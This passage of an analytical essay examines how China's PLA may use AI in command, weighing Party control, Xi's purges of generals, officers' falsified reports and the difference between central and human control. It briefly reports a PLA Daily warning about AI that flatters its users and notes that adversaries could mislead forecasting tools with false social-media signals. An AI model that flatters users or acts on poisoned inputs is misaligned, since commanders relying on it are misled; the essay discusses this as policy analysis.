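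Lim acknowledges that this problem affects software that relies on sensors far less, because sensor data doesn't come from officers worried about their careers. Much of the software CSET describes relies on sensors, and the forecasting tools draw on news and social media. His objection therefore applies mainly to planning software, which needs accurate information about what a unit can do. However, Bresnick and colleagues point out that an opponent could mislead the forecasting tools by flooding social media with false signals.

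### Replacing judgment or improving it

The claim that AI will make up for weak officers can mean that software will improve an officer's judgment by giving him a clearer picture, better options or more practice. It can also mean that software will replace his judgment, either openly or because he approves whatever appears on the screen. The first meaning fits the human-command reading and the second fits the autonomy reading, so the claim can't be assigned to either camp until the people making it say which they mean.

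A little arithmetic shows why the two are hard to keep apart. Let s be the share of the software's plans that are good. The officer catches a share c of the bad plans and replaces each with a good one, but he also replaces a share f of the good plans with bad ones. Then

share of good plans carried out = s + (1 − s)c − s·f.

Suppose the software produces good plans 80 percent of the time. A capable officer catches half of the bad plans and spoils 5 percent of the good ones, which raises the share of good plans to 86 percent. A weak officer can't tell good plans from bad ones and rejects a fifth of each, which lowers the share to 68 percent. If he would manage only 50 percent by himself, the software helps him a great deal, but the 68 percent they reach together is still below the 80 percent the software reaches alone.

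The dilemma does not depend on these invented numbers. An officer improves on the software's results only if (1 − s)c is greater than s·f. If the software is right 80 percent of the time, he has to be more than four times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. Leaders who believed their officers were weak would therefore have a reason to take away their power to override the software, and that reason would get stronger as the software improved. This is the strongest link between the substitution thesis and the autonomy reading.

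AI fails to make up for weak officers in unfamiliar situations. If the enemy does something new and the software is right only 40 percent of the time, a capable officer raises the result to 68 percent, while a weak one raises it to only 44 percent. Inability to deal with the unexpected is one of the "five incapables", so weak officers and software trained on the expected would tend to fail together. The PLA lacks combat data as well as combat experience, as Bresnick and colleagues note, so it can't simply use data to make up for inexperience.

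Liu reported that PLA Daily had warned about AI that flatters its users. This danger is also most serious for weak officers, who are less likely than good commanders to notice when a program's output is slanted to agree with them, and so more likely to trust a mistaken judgment because the program supports it.

Several analysts describe uses of AI that are clearly meant to improve officers. Bresnick and colleagues write that PLA officers and soldiers already train with AI that simulates battlefields and imitates opponents. FPRI describes wargaming platforms and predictive models as China's substitute for direct combat experience, so these tools would make up for something officers lack without replacing the officers. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects simulation both to train inexperienced forces and to produce data for an eventual "command brain".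 Simulations used to train officers could therefore help build a system that takes over some of their work, though she reports that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect.

The CSET study can't show how the PLA divides its money between the two aims, because the researchers largely set aside requests about education and training for later papers. Those requests are the most likely to be about improving officers.

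Nouwens also applies the thesis to loyalty, suggesting that the leadership could seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal officers if corruption continues at the top. Software that improves an officer's command would not help here, because it would make a disloyal general more dangerous. The leadership would need software that bypassed him or watched him. CSET describes requests for tools to score personnel by the risky websites they have registered on and to screen the online activity of thousands of people, although the researchers often couldn't tell whether the PLA meant to watch its own members. A leadership that distrusts its officers can therefore buy surveillance tools, which already exist and are cheaper than an artificial commander.

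### Between a request and a rule

Before a PLA unit can use what it requested, a supplier has to win the contract, deliver a product and pass the PLA's tests. The true success rates are unknown, but if half of the requests led to a contract, half of those contracts produced something that worked, and half of the working products entered regular service, one request in eight would end up in use. CSET reports small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and infers that the PLA is trying out prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed.

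The study leaves the measurement of adoption to others and has no information on how well the systems perform in tests or in the field. A month later, the same researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that their analysis showed "the PLA is delivering", but their first example was swarms that it "is developing". Chinese television has shown some of the swarms flying, but a purchasing request is not evidence that a system has been delivered.

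Rules for human approval are set later still. A supplier might build a screen on which an officer has to confirm each target, and a brigade might then switch the confirmation off for an exercise and leave it off. Another supplier might deliver software that can assign targets automatically, and headquarters might forbid that setting. The PLA could have published the same request in both cases. To find out which had happened, an analyst would need the operating manual, the unit's standing orders or an exercise log showing when officers approved or rejected the software's proposals.

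## Party control as evidence for both readings

A PLA commander shares authority with a political officer, and both answer to a Party committee. Some analysts infer from this system that the Party will refuse to hand combat decisions to machines. Others think that a Party that watches its officers so closely might trust machines more than it trusts them.

### Who commands a Chinese brigade

The Central Military Commission, at the top of the military command, exists on paper as both a Party body and a state body, normally with the same members. Since 2017 it has had seven seats, for a chairman, two vice chairmen and four other members. Xi has authority over the commission's decisions under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system. Lim thinks operational authority may now run through Xi and his personal staff, which would make the rest of the commission largely ceremonial.

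*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army analysis, describes the political officer system in the ground forces. From the company upward, every unit has a political officer whose authority equals the commander's. The commander handles tactics and operations, and the political officer handles loyalty, education, morale and discipline. The political officer is secretary of the unit's Party committee, and the commander is his deputy. The committee votes on major decisions, and both officers must accept the result. For an operational plan, the staff writes a draft, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. The political officer also reports on the commander's loyalty, and his chain of command bypasses the commander.

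PLA Daily's phrase "the commander decides" therefore simplifies how the PLA makes decisions even without AI.

The brigade at the port has two minutes to respond, which is too little time for a committee to meet and vote. In an urgent case, the PLA lets the commander or the political officer decide alone, but that officer must refer the decision to the committee afterwards for review. During the attack, the Party relies on one officer whom it has vetted and can punish later. Party control over air defense thus works mainly before the attack, through plans and the choice of officers, and after it, through review.

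Software would fit into this arrangement more easily than one might expect. A committee could approve the program's settings in advance, read its log afterwards, and punish the officer who switched it on if something went wrong.

Some of the Army's evidence is old. Its source for the two officers' equal authority is a set of regulations that PLA Daily printed in 1995, and its source for the exception in urgent cases is a military encyclopedia from the 1990s. The details may have changed under Xi, although Jones and colleagues still describe shared command in 2026.

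According to the analysis, the need for agreement can also slow decisions, and the PLA is looking at AI as a way to speed them up. This complicates the argument from speed, which treats approval as a single step. In the earlier invented example, AI cut sensing and planning to two minutes, and the commander needed two more to approve. If the political officer needed another two, approval would take four minutes out of six. The PLA could save two minutes by dropping the political officer's approval and keeping the commander's. That would keep a human in the loop but reduce the Party's control.

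### The argument from control

On one reading, the Party will keep command decisions with people because its rule depends on its command of the army and it doesn't control decisions that software makes. The South China Morning Post's story about the virtual commander used this reasoning to get from "the Party commands the gun" to a ban on AI in command. Nouwens gives the argument some support by listing political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, along with bias, unreliability, and shortages of talent and trustworthy data.

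The argument's weak step is the claim that the Party doesn't control what software decides. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) report nearly the opposite hope among the Chinese theorists they read, who expect people and machines working together to greatly improve the PLA's centralized decision-making. Bassler and Noon conclude that intelligentization "clearly seeks to build a highly centralized" process. "Clearly" is too strong, since they also call the Chinese writings "not authoritative" and note that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan.

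The theorists Bassler and Noon describe expect autonomous systems to gradually replace people in frontline combat, but they want AI to support operational commanders' decisions by turning sensor data into sets of targets. Bassler and Noon care about centralization mainly because it could be a weakness, and they advise the US military to study how to attack it.

Such an attack would be a hard test of the argument from control. If jamming cut the port off from headquarters, the brigade could rely on its commander's judgment or on software following rules headquarters had written the week before. The commander might understand the situation better, but a leadership that cared most about having its orders carried out could prefer the software.

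Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, makes a similar claim about a more authoritative text, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University. (The Academy of Military Science publishes a separate textbook under the same title.) According to Mayer, the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than delegate them, and senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail. Mayer also expects ideology to hold AI back, because the systems will have to be politically reliable. The short article thus contains both the idea that Party control limits AI and the idea that it encourages AI.

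Mayer's evidence is thin. The article cites another scholar's work on Chinese strategy, rather than a passage in the textbook, for the claim about centralized decisions, and gives that work two different dates. It cites an essay on China's nuclear program for the claim about tighter Party control. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, quotes almost nothing from the textbook. The US Air Force's Air University has translated the textbook into English, so readers can check what it says about command before citing Mayer's summary as PLA doctrine.

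### The argument from distrust

The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command makes the opposite case most bluntly in its Pamphlet 525-92, *The Operational Environment 2024-2034*. According to a passage quoted in SOFREP's *Army Identifies China's Emerging Precision Attack Strategy*, China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, "especially at the lower levels", and want as far as possible to take "the individual soldier" out of decisions and rely on "machine-driven guidance" instead.

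Inside Telecom prints the same sentence without the words "especially at the lower levels" and doesn't mark the cut. Its readers would take the passage as a claim about the whole PLA, including its generals.

Even in full, the passage is hard to interpret. It refers to an "individual soldier" at a lower level, not a theater commander, and "guidance" normally goes to a person who then acts on it. Corruption among junior ranks also tends to involve things like stolen fuel or forged maintenance records, which an army can deal with by automating its warehouses, without automating its missile batteries.

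The passage cites no Chinese document in which leaders express this wish. Sullivan (2025), who was the command's intelligence chief, describes the pamphlet in *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* as a study of 12 conditions found in large wars, with implications for the US Army, so Chinese AI is not its main subject. The Army's later analysis of political officers deals directly with the PLA's command system, but mentions AI only as a way to "streamline decisionmaking". The pamphlet's sentence is therefore better treated as the US Army's opinion about Chinese motives than as evidence of them.

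Nouwens is more careful, saying only that the leadership "could" use AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers if corruption at the top continues. Corruption cases there have continued since she wrote in October 2025, but she described AI-enabled command as distant. She suggests watching whether Chinese civilian organizations succeed with AI decision-making, as a rough measure of how far the PLA could get. Their results would help show what the PLA can build, but not whether Xi wants it.

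### A commission of two

The evidence that Xi distrusts his generals became much stronger in 2026. On January 24 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. The Party had already expelled He Weidong, the other vice chairman, and Miao Hua, another member, according to Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025). Lim describes Zhang and Liu as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The only remaining member of the commission besides Xi was Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

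Outsiders don't know why Xi moved against the two generals. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) advises caution about rumors of a coup plot, resistance to an invasion of Taiwan, and leaked nuclear secrets. It relies instead on a PLA Daily editorial, which accused the two of having "gravely trampled upon" the chairman responsibility system. In the translation Erickson (2026) posted, the editorial also calls on the troops to obey Xi and remain "highly centralized".

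Eight days after Lim published his essay on August 20, China removed both men from the state commission, which left two active members out of seven, according to Reuters (2026). On September 21 the Party expelled them. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) quotes the official charges, which include disloyalty, corruption involving very large sums of money, and having "formed cliques and factions". In late October the Party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, including these two, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported.

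The same meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, which the purge had left with no PLA officers. It left the commission's vacancies open, so Zhang was still its only member besides Xi, according to the Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

Lim wrote in August that one meeting of the Central Committee would be enough to refill the commission, and that Xi's failure to do so suggested he could tolerate the vacancies. Xi had such a meeting in October and left the seats empty, which supports Lim's interpretation. But Xi may simply be waiting a year for the next Party congress, which is due in 2027 and would normally bring a new commission.

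The gaps extend further down. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts are permanently filled. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that new full generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts.

This evidence doesn't show what Xi wants from AI. Command is already about as centralized as it can be, in a commission of two people, so centralizing it does not require AI. The timing is also a problem for the argument from distrust. Lim cites Joel Wuthnow, another PLA specialist, who considers the disruption temporary and expects better-credentialed commanders in the late 2020s. If AI-enabled command is as distant as Nouwens reports, it could arrive after Xi has replaced the generals he distrusts with his own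 picks.

### Plots and disobedience

A distrustful leader may fear that officers will ignore his orders, or that they will act together without orders. Whether he should prefer machines depends on which of these he fears.

Suppose an unauthorized attack needs the cooperation of five officers, and each has a 30 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If software replaces four of them, the plotter needs only one officer, and the chance rises to 30 percent.

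Now suppose Xi gives a lawful order and each officer has a 95 percent chance of obeying. All five obey about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With the software, only one officer has to obey, so the order goes through 95 percent of the time.

These invented numbers illustrate a real conflict. The same officers who might block Xi's order might also block a plot against him, so replacing them with software removes both checks. The PLA's pairing of commanders with political officers suggests that the Party has long worried about plots and will accept some delay to prevent them. A leader with that worry has good reason to keep people at several points in the chain of command.

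Zhang and Liu are accused of trampling on the chairman responsibility system, which sounds like disobedience, and of forming factions, which is closer to conspiracy, so the charges fit both fears. Factions also weaken the case for keeping officers in command, because the calculation behind it holds only if officers decide independently. Five members of one clique may offer hardly more protection than one officer. But if software replaced them, Xi would have to worry about who maintains it, because a faction that controlled the software would need very few other people.

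### Frightened officers and bad data

Lim's main objection to the argument from distrust is that officers' false reports also end up in planning software. Lim argues that the purges encourage such reports, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear tell the leadership what it wants to hear. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise expected the purge to breed mistrust and anxiety (2026).

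FPRI had made a similar argument in March 2025. It warned that intelligence officers soften reports for fear of contradicting the leadership, and that planning software trained on those reports could lead Xi to overestimate his chances in a war over Taiwan. FPRI doesn't name a PLA system trained this way.

Lim has some evidence that false reporting is a problem. Disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". In PLA Daily, the Chinese term for data fabrication appeared 6 times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. The increase fits the purges, but also the regulations, since editors would be expected to promote a new rule. A campaign against fabrication can produce more articles about it even while fabrication falls. The regulations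 also predate the January investigations, although earlier purges could have had the same effect.

PLA Daily's writers know that AI needs good data. Lim found about 340 articles connecting AI with training data or data quality. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were another 71 in the first half of 2026. One article warns that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. Lim found none that linked bad data for military AI to officers' fear of the purges. He offers two explanations: nobody in the PLA has noticed the connection, or nobody can publish it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. He bases his case only on the second, arguing that the PLA can't use its press to fix a problem it can't name there. The PLA could still discuss the problem in classified reports.

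When the software is assigning missions, the false reports are fairly harmless if every commander exaggerates by the same amount, but dangerous if fear makes every unit look the same. Suppose 90 percent of one brigade's launchers work and only 50 percent of another's. If both commanders add five points, the software receives 95 and 55 and still gives the mission to the right brigade. If both are frightened into reporting 95, it can't distinguish between them.

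A general who reads the same two reports has the same problem. He has some advantage over the software, because he might know that one of the commanders tends to exaggerate, or he might send somebody to count the launchers. But the PLA could also fit the launchers with sensors that report their own condition, which would require much less trust in machines than letting them make decisions. Lim's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI can make up for a frightened officer corps, but it is weaker evidence about whether Xi will try, because leaders often adopt remedies that don't work.

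### What PLA authors leave out

Lim found that writers in PLA Daily rarely defend human command as a way to protect Party control. In his collection of articles, operational arguments for human command outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. The writers discuss the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, and base their case on responsibility for war. If the Party kept people in command mainly to protect its own control, they could safely say so, and one would expect many of them to.

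Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio because it measures the argument's language, not its purpose. Professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, so an officer who defends the commander's authority in purely operational terms may also be defending the officer corps against political interference.

The vocabulary is another problem, because operational terms are almost certain to appear in these articles, whatever the author thinks about the Party. Even the phrase "the commander decides" contains one. A ratio of 20 to one means that about 5 percent of the arguments concern Party control. If articles about tank training mention Party control just as rarely, the ratio reflects only how PLA authors write about fighting. Lim could test this by applying the same search terms to articles unrelated to AI.

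The finding is still a problem for the argument from control. It suggests that the official case for human command doesn't depend on the Party's special position, so analysts who attribute that case to Party control are adding a motive that the authors seldom give.

In their review for RAND, Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors also seem to neglect the political reliability of AI. Mayer expected ideological filters in the training data of Chinese military AI, but the review found no PLA research on how to build them. Both arguments would lead one to expect some, because the Party would want researchers to study the danger if it feared losing control to machines, and to make sure the machines obeyed if it hoped to rely on them.

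Wang and colleagues offer secrecy as one explanation for such gaps, and it is plausible here because an article on how military AI might disobey the Party would be politically sensitive. Another possibility is that most PLA software is still so limited that nobody worries about its loyalty, since a program that ranks radar tracks, for example, has no way to disobey the Party. If so, articles on political reliability should start to appear as the PLA gives language models more work in headquarters.

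### Central, human and local control

Much of the confusion comes from using "control" to mean three different things. Central control means the leadership's orders determine what happens. Human control means a person makes the choice. A field commander's control is a form of human control in which the officer on the spot makes the choice. An army can have human control without giving the choice to a field commander, and it can have central control without any human control, as five ways of defending the port show.

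| Arrangement | Central control | Human choice during the attack | Brigade commander's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters approves every shot | High | Yes, at headquarters | Low |
| Batteries fire by rules that headquarters wrote | High, if the rules fit the attack | None | Low |
| The commander picks from options that headquarters' software ranks | Moderate to high | Yes | Partial |
| The commander decides alone, cut off from headquarters | Low | Yes | High |
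| Software changes its own rules, cut off from headquarters | Low | None | Low |

The argument from control treats central control and human control as the same thing. A Party determined to keep central control would reject the last arrangement and dislike the fourth. It could accept any of the first three, including one in which the batteries fire without a human decision.

The argument from distrust is flawed in a different way, because it equates field commanders' loss of authority with a loss of human control. Xi could take decisions away from brigade commanders by having headquarters approve every shot. That would require good communications and a large staff, but no autonomous weapons. The centralized PLA that Bassler and Noon describe is as consistent with this arrangement as with automated batteries. PLA Daily's claim that "the commander decides" is also consistent with it, unless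 the author specifies which commander.

The arrangement with ranked options is the easiest to misread. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) points out that commanders can keep their formal authority while algorithms determine which information they see, which targets come first and which actions look feasible: "Human agency is not displaced, but it is conditioned." In Zhao and colleagues' drone-defense software, for example, the score R determined which plans counted as good. If headquarters set that score for every brigade, it could steer hundreds of decisions without giving an order, while each commander still chose from the options on his screen.

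Such a system would suit a Party that wants both obedience and somebody to hold responsible. An analyst who favors human command could point to the officer's choice, and one who favors autonomy could point to how little the system left him to decide. The Party's insistence on control is about equally likely under either reading, so it does little to help choose between them. A PLA regulation stating who may change the score and whether a brigade commander may override the ranking would be much better evidence.
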